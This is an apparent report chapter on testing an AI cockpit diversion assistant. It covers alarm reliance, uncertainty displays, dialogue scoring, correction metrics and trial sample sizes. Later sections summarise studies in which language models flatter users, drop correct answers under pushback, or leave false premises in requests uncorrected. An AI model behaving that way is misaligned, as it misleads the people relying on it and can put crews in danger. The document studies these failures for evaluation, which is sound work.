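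Students with the aid that gave false alarms acted on 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the aid that missed failures. They also did worse on the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, even in trials with no failure and no alarm. They seem to have kept checking the gauge when the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure. False alarms had therefore damaged their responses to both alarms and silence. The students whose aid missed failures detected 95% of them themselves, but they knew what kind of mistake to expect and saw it dozens of times, so crews whose assistant rarely misses anything would probably be less watchful.

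In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar asymmetry with 60 students, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after a red or green cue. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but showed no sign of doing so when only 75% were, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups. Varying the accuracy of the green cues, by contrast, had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones.

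The researchers measured compliance and reliance with signal detection theory, which describes how readily a person reports a problem. The threshold for reporting one is *c* = −0.5 × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2). Compliance is the threshold without an aid minus the threshold after an alarm. Reliance is the threshold after an all-clear minus the threshold without an aid.

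For example, crews without an assistant might question 84% of unusable airports and 16% of usable ones, so *c* is 0. After an alarm they question 98% and 50%, so *c* falls to −1 and compliance is 1. If they still question 84% and 16% when the assistant is silent, reliance is 0, because its silence has not changed how readily they question an airport. Whether zero reliance is good depends on how often the assistant is silent when an airport is unusable.

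False alarms do not always do more damage than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* cites a study in which the two had similar effects on trust when both were easy to recognise. It also notes that a false alarm may only delay a train, while a miss may kill someone. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings. It also mentions an experiment in which false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. Testers should therefore report separately how crews respond to justified objections, false corrections, correct silence and mistaken silence.

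### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier example of wrong plans, only about one in six of the assistant's objections was justified in service. If errors are rarer still, even a much more accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the assistant checks every runway the crew enter. It alerts them to 95% of wrong entries and mistakenly to 2% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 entries in a trial where half are wrong, and for 10,000 in service, where one in 1,000 is wrong.

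| | Trial | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 5,000 | 10 |
| True alarms | 4,750 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 199.8 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 98% | 4.5% |
| Share of silences that are correct | 95% | 99.995% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, and in service it classifies 98% of entries correctly. But its positive predictive value falls from 98% to 4.5%, so crews in service get 21 false alarms for every true one. According to the review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, positive predictive value strongly affects reliance when it is below about 75%.

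Designers often set alarm thresholds very low, accepting many false alarms in order to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. It can defeat its purpose if users stop responding. Suppose a less sensitive version of the runway check catches 80% of wrong entries and flags 0.1% of right ones. It gives 8 true and about 10 false alarms in 10,000 entries. If crews act on 90% of its true alarms, they correct 7.2 errors. If they act on half of the original version's true alarms, they correct 4.75. The original, more sensitive version corrects more errors only if crews act on more than 76% of its true alarms (7.2 ÷ 9.5), and only a trial with realistically rare errors can show whether they do.

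Timing involves a similar trade-off. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that an early alert gives people time to prepare but is more likely to be false, because the threat may disappear. An assistant that objects as soon as the captain mentions B will sometimes object to a plan he was about to drop. If it waits until he enters B into the flight computer, it will be wrong less often but leave the crew less time.

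### Displaying context and uncertainty

One way to help people reject wrong advice is to give them the information they need to judge it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Online participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. They all saw charts of the planned descent, made a decision, received the AI's recommendation and decided again. Some also saw information about satellites, dust storms and the entry angle beforehand.

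In the first phase, with 90 participants, the AI was always right. Participants' final agreement with it averaged about 90% whether or not they had the additional information, so a developer who tested only correct advice would have seen little reason to display that information. In the second phase, with another 90 participants, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. Participants with the additional information agreed with its wrong recommendations significantly less often, though they still agreed with about 40% of them. They also tended to agree more often with its correct recommendations. Using the additional information took more effort and was more mentally demanding.

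The comparison somewhat overstates the display's benefit. Participants without the weather information could not have recognised the conditions in which the AI failed, just as a crew without the closure notice could not know that B was unusable. The experiment is good evidence for putting the relevant facts on the screen, but it does not show how best to arrange them. Asking participants to rate each chart as good, bad or doubtful had no significant effect on their final agreement with the AI.

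Showing how confident the AI is has been less successful. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 images of skin spots before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on 12. One group saw no measure of the AI's confidence, a second saw its raw confidence as a percentage, and a third saw a percentage calibrated to match how often the AI was right. A fourth group saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, for instance that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar spots benign and be right on 51 of those.

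Only the people shown the frequency format switched to the AI's answer more often when it was more confident. But when people in this group had been right and the AI was wrong, they still switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 decisions, compared with 8 of 18 without any confidence figure. None of the differences between the four displays was significant. There was therefore no improvement in rejecting wrong advice that could have made people less likely to accept correct advice.

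The AI's own mistakes help explain this. It classified one cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of the participants had initially recognised it as cancer. A display that leads people to follow the AI's confidence more closely cannot protect them from errors the AI makes with high confidence. Low confidence does not always help either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence figures did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also describes an experiment in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept the AI's answers but no more accurate.

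Language models also raise the question of which part of an answer is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people agreed with the model.

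| Uncertainty displayed for | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

Word-by-word uncertainty significantly increased overall agreement, with no sign that the increase was limited to cases where the model was right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Here too, none of the displays reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

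People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step searched the web in about 25% of cases, compared with 34% for people who saw none, and they opened fewer of the links in the answers. This effect was visible in the logs but not in the agreement rates. They may have felt that the checking was already done. In a trial of the diversion assistant, a first officer might similarly open the airport notices less often because the proposal comes with a detailed breakdown of its uncertainty. If the AI's errors in the trial happen to be easy to spot, the final choices of airport might not reflect this drop in checking.

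### Explanations and forced reflection

An explanation helps people catch an error only if they can check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, "B is the best option because it is nearest" gives the crew little to check, while "B's long runway is open, according to yesterday's notice" lets them see that the data are old. Explanations can also make people accept more of both correct and incorrect advice, as the earlier results on RAIR and RSR showed, so testers should always include correct advice with the same type of explanation.

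Designers can also make people think before they accept the AI's advice, for instance by delaying it or asking for their own judgement first. *AI Watchdog* reports that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in simple decisions, but that they don't work everywhere. In an experiment with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, none of three such measures reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

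*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forced reflection on longer AI output. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in each of three plans. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

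People who examined assumptions overlooked the errors least often, and those who considered changes overlooked them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without prompts. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected a sound plan, so there was no clear sign that reflection made people less likely to accept correct output. However, the experiment included only two sound plans, one of them a short warm-up, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

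The apparent advantage of examining assumptions is uncertain. This group's feedback was the most accurate in the raw figures, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of being accurate were 55% lower than without prompts. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not measurably reduce the number of errors they overlooked.

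A prompt can slow people down even if they still accept every correct proposal. Suppose the diversion assistant makes crews enter the usable runway length before they accept an airport, which takes 20 seconds. If 97 of 100 proposals are good, crews spend about 32 minutes confirming good advice. If the prompt also helps them catch two of the three bad proposals instead of one, it prevents one mistake. The extra time is worth it if that mistake is a landing on a runway that is too short, as long as the crew have 20 seconds to spare. The same prompt before every change of radio frequency would probably take up more attention than it saves.

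## Measuring spoken and multimedia dialogue

When an assistant talks with its users, a correction may take several turns. For example, the captain announces B, the assistant mentions a closure, the captain asks which runway it means, and the first officer looks for the notice. In multimedia dialogue, people and the system exchange information by speech, text, graphics, gesture or augmented reality, often using several at once. The captain may name one airport while pointing at another, and the assistant may answer by voice while the map shows a route. The hidden experimenter in the Bremen trial similarly used both a voice and a headset. Researchers have measured dialogue quality for decades, but their best-known scheme can favour short, smooth conversations, and conversations in which somebody corrects a mistake are rarely short or smooth.

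### PARADISE and PROMISE

In the 1990s, many spoken systems answered simple enquiries, such as when a train leaves. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a general formula for scoring them:

Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

The first term measures task success, κ. Testers list the items the person and the system must exchange, such as the departure city and the time, and compare their values at the end of the dialogue with an answer key. Then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of items that match the key and P(E) is the share expected to match by chance. Each c measures the effort the dialogue took, such as the number of utterances or of repairs (utterances spent clearing up a misunderstanding). N converts κ and each c to standard deviations from their averages so that they can be added. A regression chooses the weights α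 and w that best predict how satisfied users say they are.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented data on 16 users of two timetable systems. One system asks users to confirm what it heard, while the other carries on unless they object. The confirming system gets more right (mean κ is 0.83, against 0.66) but averages 27 repair utterances per dialogue, against 10. The regression gives κ a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so the confirming system scores −0.44 and the other 0.44. With these weights, about ten extra repair utterances cancel the benefit of raising κ from 0.46 to 1. A traveller might accept more errors in exchange for fewer repairs, but a crew low on fuel shouldn't.

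The formula does even worse in a human-error case. If the captain asks for B, an assistant that agrees and loads the route needs two turns and no repairs, while one that objects may need seven turns, most of them repairs. If the key contains what the captain asked for, the agreeing assistant also gets full credit for success. If the key contains A, the objecting assistant gets credit for the result but still loses points for the turns it took. The weights also depend on satisfaction ratings, and a crew that never learned about the closure may be very satisfied.

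Walker and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Their success measure, κ, does not distinguish better solutions from worse ones, and a better solution may require a dialogue with higher costs. They suggest replacing κ with a task-specific measure. For the diversion, testers can base that measure on the ground truth and leave necessary corrections out of the costs. PARADISE users already label each utterance with the item it concerns, so testers can count the turns spent on the choice of airport separately from those spent on a misheard frequency.

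*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE can predict users' ratings but can't distinguish between groups of users. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

*PROMISE* (Beringer, Kartal and colleagues, 2002) extended the scheme to SmartKom, a German research system that accepted speech and gestures and also read facial expressions. It added penalties for factors such as gesture duration and poor synchrony between speech and graphics. It also described three ways to combine speech with gesture: the system can take whichever input it recognises first, keep only what both have in common, or use everything. If the captain says "B" while pointing at A, the first rule picks whichever airport the system recognises first, the second leaves none, and the third leaves both.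 A test of the diversion assistant should include this conflict and require the assistant to ask which airport he means.

PROMISE also divides task success into four classes, according to whether the user finished the task and whether the user cooperated, and gives each class its own weight. This avoids penalising a system when a user refuses to take part properly. But the paper gives no test for recognising an uncooperative user. A first officer who refuses to follow the assistant to B could easily be classed as uncooperative, although in an AI-error case testers hope to see that refusal.

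### Four reasons for a repair

A single count of repairs combines four kinds of event that need different remedies. Testers can tell them apart by comparing what the person intended, what the person said, what the system recorded and what is true.

| Event | Example | How to recognise it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misheard | The captain says "A" and the assistant records B | The log differs from the sound recording | Share of critical items recorded wrongly, and share of these put right before the system uses them |
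| The system understood but is wrong | It records a question about B's runway correctly and answers that the runway is open | The answer contradicts the ground truth | Share of wrong answers that the crew query or reject |
| The person misspoke | The captain means A but says "B" | His words differ from his intention | Share of slips that somebody queries before they take effect |
| The person is wrong | The captain means B and says "B" | His intention contradicts the ground truth | Share of wrong plans that the assistant challenges, and share that the captain then gives up |

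A better microphone helps only with the first event. Asking the captain to repeat himself may also reveal a slip, but if he is wrong about the runway, he will say "B" again.

The captain's intention is the hardest of these to establish. Testers can ask him shortly afterwards where he meant to go, but by then he may have convinced himself of a more flattering account. An entry he made earlier in the flight plan is better evidence. Testers can also have a confederate make the slip on cue, because slips are easy to act, unlike mistaken beliefs.

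A speech recognition error can look like a false correction. Suppose the captain names airport A, but the assistant records airport B and warns that B's long runway is closed. The crew hear a baffling objection to a good plan, and an observer would probably score it as a false correction. The developer can see from the log that the assistant reasoned correctly from the wrong word, and so needs to improve the speech recognition rather than the airport data.

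### Measures of correction

Once testers know which event occurred, they can score how the dialogue dealt with it. Most of these measures are shares, and the denominators matter:

- **Challenge rate:** errors that the other side challenges, divided by all errors. Testers report it separately for the crew's errors and the assistant's.
- **Time to resolution:** turns and seconds from the statement that introduces the error until every channel is right again, together with the share of errors that nobody resolves.
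- **Uptake:** justified objections after which the person gives up the error, divided by all justified objections delivered.
- **Capitulation:** justified objections that the assistant drops without new evidence, divided by the justified objections that the person disputes.
- **Persistence in a false correction:** false corrections that the assistant repeats after receiving valid evidence, divided by the false corrections that the person answers with such evidence.
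- **Channel conflict:** the share of critical items on which voice, screen or headset disagree, how long the conflict lasts, and whether the crew notice.

Suppose the assistant raises 40 justified objections, captains dispute 10 of them, and the assistant drops 4 of those 10. Its capitulation rate is 40%. Dividing by all 40 objections would give 10%, which mostly reflects how often the captains accepted the objections. Persistence should be measured alongside capitulation, because an assistant that never gives way gets a perfect score on capitulation and the worst possible score on persistence.

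Tests should include separate, planned cases where the speech and the map display disagree. Spoken words are gone in a second or two, while the map stays visible, so a crew that heard "A" may fly the displayed route to B. Testers can create this conflict by delaying the map's update, then check whether the crew follow the speech or the map.

An invented dialogue for each direction shows how the scoring works. In the human-error dialogue, the captain announces B. Eight seconds later, the assistant says that B's long runway is closed. The captain answers that he landed there last month, so the assistant repeats that the runway is closed and displays the notice. The first officer reads the notice aloud, and the captain chooses A. The assistant says it has loaded the route to A, but the map shows the route to B for another 20 seconds. It changes 70 seconds after the captain announced B.

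In the AI-error dialogue, the first officer proposes A, which is suitable. The assistant objects that A is closed for snow clearance. Ten seconds later the first officer replies that a newer notice has reopened it, but the assistant repeats its objection. The captain asks the controller, who confirms that A is open, and the captain passes this on. The assistant withdraws its objection 55 seconds after raising it.

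| Measure | Human-error dialogue | AI-error dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | By the assistant, after 8 s | By the first officer, after 10 s |
| Resolution | 7 turns, 70 s | 7 turns, 55 s |
| Uptake | Yes | Not applicable; the crew rightly kept A |
| Capitulation | No, although the captain disputed the objection | Not applicable |
| Persistence | Not applicable | One repetition after the first officer cited the notice |
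| Channel conflict | 20 s | None |

Both errors took seven turns to resolve, so turn count doesn't distinguish them. Nearly all the turns in the human-error dialogue were useful, whereas those in the AI-error dialogue resulted from the assistant's outdated data. Whether the assistant was unreasonable to repeat its objection depends on whether it could have looked up the newer notice. If it could not, asking the crew to confirm with the controller would have been a sensible reply.

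### Graded challenge and read-back

Airline crew training has a scale for how firmly to object. In the 1990s, Robert Besco proposed four steps, known as PACE, for a copilot who thinks the captain is making a mistake: probe, alert, challenge, emergency. The copilot starts with a question and becomes more direct if the captain doesn't respond. An AI assistant can use the same steps.

| Step | What the copilot does | What the diversion assistant might say or do |
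|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks about the plan | "Have you seen today's notices for B?" |
| Alert | States the problem | "B's long runway is closed." |
| Challenge | Says the plan is unsuitable and offers another | "We can't land at B. Turn towards A within two minutes." |
| Emergency | Warns of immediate danger and, if necessary, takes over | Repeats the warning by voice and on the display, and alerts the controller if it has authority to do so |

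Testers can record the assistant's starting step, the highest step it reaches, the step at which the crew act and the time left when they do. An assistant that stops at a probe may leave the captain unaware that anything is wrong, while one that begins with an emergency warning will do the most harm when it is mistaken. The right starting step therefore depends on how strong the evidence is and how soon the plan becomes irreversible.

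Making a correction firmer doesn't always help. At Überlingen, the TCAS messages became more urgent, but none addressed the controller's instruction, which was the captain's reason for descending. Addressing the person's reason ("this takes priority over the controller's instruction") may work better than repeating the correction more forcefully, and testers should score whether the assistant does so.

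Little research exists on polite and assertive machines. In a 2004 experiment reported by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller, people diagnosed faults in a simulated aircraft engine with help from an automated aid. One version of the aid waited until they had finished a task, while the other interrupted and pressed them. People diagnosed more faults correctly with the polite version and trusted it more, and its politeness largely made up for lower reliability. Trust based on politeness could make people less likely to catch the aid's errors, so testers should try each tone with both right and wrong advice.

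People's impressions are a poor guide to which tone works. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied voice conversations in which an AI either argued for one side of an issue or stayed neutral. When the AI was sycophantic, flattering people or agreeing to please them, they felt it was closer to their own views, especially if it took a side. But their ratings of its persuasiveness did not match how much their opinions had changed. Asking captains which assistant was more convincing would therefore be a weak substitute for measuring uptake. Neither experiment tested people who had committed to a mistaken plan. A more direct trial would present the closure to some crews as a probe and to others as a challenge, and deliver false corrections in the same two tones.

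Pilots and controllers also use read-back, in which the pilot repeats an instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. The diversion assistant can do the same by saying "Destination B, correct?" before it loads a route. This catches mishearing and many slips, but a captain who mistakenly thinks B is the right choice will confirm it, so a high read-back rate is not evidence that the assistant corrects bad decisions. Testers should also have the assistant occasionally read back a wrong value, because people can get into the habit of saying "correct" without listening.

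Read-back is also useful in the other direction. A captain who answers the warning with "B's long runway closed, going to A" shows that he received the key fact, which "roger" or a tap on the screen wouldn't confirm.

### Whether language models correct false claims

Large language models can converse freely, and Penda's AI Consult already uses one. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* assumes that aviation assistants will not use generative AI for now, because its author interprets EU law as barring such models from safety-critical systems. The results below therefore apply more directly to clinics and offices than to cockpits.

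A false belief may be buried in a request, as when the captain asks for the best arrival route into B. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by giving eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside an ordinary work request that specified a task and a format. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eight, from 98.7% to 79.7%. Inside a request, each model let pass between 19% and 90% of the claims it had corrected when they stood alone.

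The requests also discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly obeying an instruction. Real users give such instructions, but a developer can tell an assistant to make an exception for safety problems. The researchers also found that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, internally registered the false words as equally surprising in both conditions. The failure seems to arise when the model selects its response, so giving the diversion assistant more airport data may not fix it. Testers should present each false belief both as a plain statement and inside a task, and count only the task version as evidence about normal use.

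*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 vision-language models would correct false descriptions of pictures. The models were shown 1,080 images and asked ten questions about each. The first three questions described an object correctly, and the other seven repeated the same false description, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the models corrected about 56% of the false descriptions when the object's identity was wrong, 41% when a property such as colour was wrong, and 15% when the location was wrong. The gap between location and the other two largely persisted when the researchers tried different wordings. This gap matters in a cockpit, where "the left runway" and "the right runway" are easy to confuse.

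Ma and colleagues don't treat every missing correction as a failure, since a listener may answer a question helpfully and ignore a harmless slip. The models they tested objected to only about 1% of correct descriptions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on users' own devices answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises as if the premises were true, but refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Both studies found few unnecessary objections but many missed corrections. A developer who makes such models challenge people more often will also have to check whether false corrections rise.

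### Whether language models hold a correct objection

Sycophancy in language models is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by asking a question, pushing back against the answer and counting how often the model changes it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way on 200 questions. After each first answer, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer for three more turns, or an opinion if the question had no right answer. The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's position by the end.

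| What the user pushed | Adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

How hard a claim was to check mattered far more than how the user argued. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies such as appeals to authority and 13.2% for emotional appeals. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) likewise found that a bare wrong statement changed image-processing models' answers more than appeals to authority or consensus did. In the diversion case, it is easy to check a notice to see whether a runway is closed, but it takes several steps to work out whether the fuel will last through a detour, a holding pattern and a second approach. Testers should include disputes that take several steps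 to check.

Many of these changes were not capitulation in the strict sense, because the model had no right answer to abandon. On the harder puzzles, models gave way in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) when they could reliably solve the puzzle, and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) when they could not. A model that can't find the right answer needs better reasoning or data, while one that abandons it needs different training or instructions. Testers can distinguish the two by asking the same question several times without pressure.

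Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also ran with maximum reasoning, and in those runs neither adopted a wrong answer to the puzzles or equations. This is encouraging, but long reasoning can take time that a crew doesn't have, so testers should measure capitulation with the response time the product will have in use.

Yang and colleagues found that 84% of final concessions first appeared after the first disagreement. A short test with only one disagreement would therefore find most of them, but it would also count some concessions that the model later takes back.

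The wording of that disagreement needs care. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined SycEval in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. SycEval is a benchmark whose results showed more sycophancy when the user objects before the model has answered than when the user objects afterwards. In the weaker versions of its script, the early objection named an alternative answer and the later one didn't. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both objections named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. The experiments used three small open models, so the effects may differ in size for larger ones, but the script has the same flaw whichever model is tested. "Are you sure?" and "No, B's runway is open" are different tests, so a comparison of two assistants is fair only if both get the same one.

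Gupta and colleagues ran each case 20 times, which can reveal capitulation that occurs in only some runs. If a model gives way in a fifth of its runs, its most likely response is still to hold firm, so a test that records only that response will show no capitulation.

Text tests can also overstate how well a voice assistant keeps to right answers under pressure. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) scored audio models separately on how often they abandoned right answers under misleading pressure and how often they corrected wrong answers when the user was right. Across three model families, the models abandoned an average of 14% of right answers when the question and the user's follow-up were both text, about 18% when only one was spoken, and 42% when both were. They corrected 31% of wrong answers in text and 23% in speech, so speech did not simply make them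 easier to persuade in general.

One older model, which abandoned 80% of its right answers in speech, raises the average considerably. The rate for the other two still rose from about 4% to between 20% and 24%. The questions were multiple-choice, and the speech was mostly synthetic. Background noise had no consistent effect at levels where the models could still do the task, which suggests that having someone speak a text-based test script matters more than adding engine noise to it.

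### What simulated users can replace

All these tests used scripted users. Developers also use a second language model to play the user, which reverses the Wizard of Oz method. A simulated captain can argue for B in thousands of wordings overnight and, unlike a fixed script, can react to what the assistant says.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such user simulators with 451 real people, using the same customer-service agent and the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and complain less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's turns. Short turns made up 1% of GPT-4o's turns and 29% of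 people's.

These differences matter especially for corrections. A simulated captain who gives up B at the first objection makes uptake look high and gives the assistant little chance to capitulate. Testers could tell the simulator to be stubborn, but then its stubbornness would be a setting they chose rather than a finding. Better instructions may not solve the problem. In a small trial by Zhou and colleagues, a prompt based on their findings made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance to people.

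The model that plays the user also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points between user models. Compared with tests on real people from four countries, the simulations underestimated the agent's success rate on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An airline with pilots from many countries can't assume that simulated speech represents them all equally well.

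Simulated users work well for testing whether the assistant notices a false belief inside a request, objects in time, keeps a justified objection and drops a mistaken one. Developers can rerun these tests after every software change. Measuring whether a captain takes in a warning, changes a plan he has announced or trusts the assistant less afterwards requires real people, because these depend on human attention and commitment. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators and a smaller set, with both easy and hard tasks, with people. For the diversion assistant, the smaller set should include captains who sincerely believe that B is open and crews who are right when the assistant objects.

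## Sample size, pass marks and official requirements

Real captains are expensive to recruit, so the part of a validation that needs them is usually small. Before the first flight, the developer should decide how many people to test, whom to compare them with, and which results would keep the product out of service.

### Comparison groups

In AI-error cases, a group without the assistant shows how many crews would have made a mistake anyway. Human-error cases also need this group, because captains sometimes notice their own mistakes. If 30% of the captains who choose B find the closure notice on their own, and 75% give up B when the assistant objects, the assistant's contribution is 45 percentage points.

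Running the assistant alone on the same cases takes little extra work and shows whether the crew improve on its results. Because the assistant is wrong in every AI-error case by design, testers should weight the cases to match real use before comparing the totals.

A product that replaces a person needs to be compared with the team that included that person. A single pilot may do better with an assistant than without one, but the airline would be giving up a first officer. Neogi and colleagues point out that a single pilot with advanced automation lacks the benefits of a second pilot and of crew resource management. DLR's *DARWIN*, a project to build digital assistants for cockpits, uses a suitable standard: at least the safety of today's full crew, at an equal or lower workload.

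A human helper on the ground may not fully replace a first officer either. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), remote co-pilots saw themselves primarily as service providers for the cockpit. This view of their role may make them slower to challenge a captain, so a remote co-pilot should not replace the two-pilot crew in the comparison.

The groups also have to be alike. In the single-pilot trial by Minaskan and colleagues, the pilots without an assistant averaged 28 years of age and 2,240 flight hours, while those with the explaining assistant averaged 48 years and 3,670 hours. Even a significant difference in results between these groups could have come from experience. In a small trial, testers should match pilots by experience, then randomly assign the members of each matched set to different groups.

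### How much 60 observations show

Suppose 30 pilots face two AI-error cases each and catch 48 of the 60 errors, or 80%. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent observations is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/60) ≈ 0.052. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 70% to 90%.

The 60 observations are not fully independent, because a pilot who checks everything will probably catch both errors. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.3, the 60 observations are equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and the margin grows from 10 to nearly 12 points. If each pilot either catches both errors or misses both, the observations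 are equivalent to only 30, and the margin is 14 points. In a two-pilot cockpit the unit is the crew, so 30 pilots form 15 crews and provide only 30 observations before any correction for correlation.

A perfect score in 60 cases also cannot exclude a true miss rate of nearly one in 20. If pilots miss a share *r* of all errors, the probability of seeing no misses in 60 independent cases is (1 − *r*)^60, which is still 5% when *r* is 4.9%. When a trial has no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

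Cockpit trials are usually far smaller. JARVIS, a European project, tested its cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots in the autumn of 2025, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, a report on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. The researchers studied, among other things, how much pilots need to be told about the AI to trust it and how it affects workload and situation awareness. A design team can learn a lot about such questions from 21 pilots, but even if each pilot were given one AI-error case and caught it, the true miss rate could still be 13%.

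Comparing two groups takes still more people, especially if the developer wants to show that the groups perform about equally. Suppose single pilots with an assistant and two-pilot crews both catch 80% of errors. Testers would need about 250 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the single pilots are more than 10 percentage points worse. Finding no significant difference in a trial as small as the one by Minaskan and colleagues does not show that the groups perform about equally.

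### Pass marks for each kind of case

A dangerous assistant can pass a trial that has only an overall pass mark. For example, in a trial of 100 cases, crews might succeed in all 70 cases where they and the assistant are both right, 14 of the 15 human-error cases and 5 of the 15 AI-error cases. Their total of 89% would clear a pass mark of 85%, although they accepted two thirds of the assistant's errors.

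Each kind of case therefore needs its own pass mark, and success in one should not make up for failure in another. The developer should write down the pass marks before the trial, because someone who has seen a catch rate of 76% can easily justify a pass mark of 75%.

Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, found little or no consensus on what counts as "good enough" performance in safety-critical settings, so projects have to write their own criteria. HAIKU, for instance, drew up a provisional validation framework with success criteria, metrics and protocols. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists it among its reports.

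The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, accepts four bases for a criterion, which would work for the diversion assistant too:

- **Requirement:** an engineering analysis sets the limit. The crew must turn towards A while they still have the required fuel.
- **Benchmark:** an existing system that everyone accepts sets the standard, such as today's two-pilot crew.
- **Norm:** the standard comes from many earlier systems instead of one.
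- **Expert judgement:** specialists agree on a figure, such as the number of needless objections that crews will tolerate.

A pass mark also has to allow for chance. If crews must catch more than 80% of AI errors, 48 catches out of 60 are not enough, because the true rate could easily be 75%. For 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 80%, crews have to catch the error in at least 54 of 60 independent cases. Even if crews really catch 90% of an assistant's errors, the assistant has only a 61% chance of passing. With 120 cases, the pass mark is 104 and the chance of passing rises to about 91%, so a developer with a good product has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

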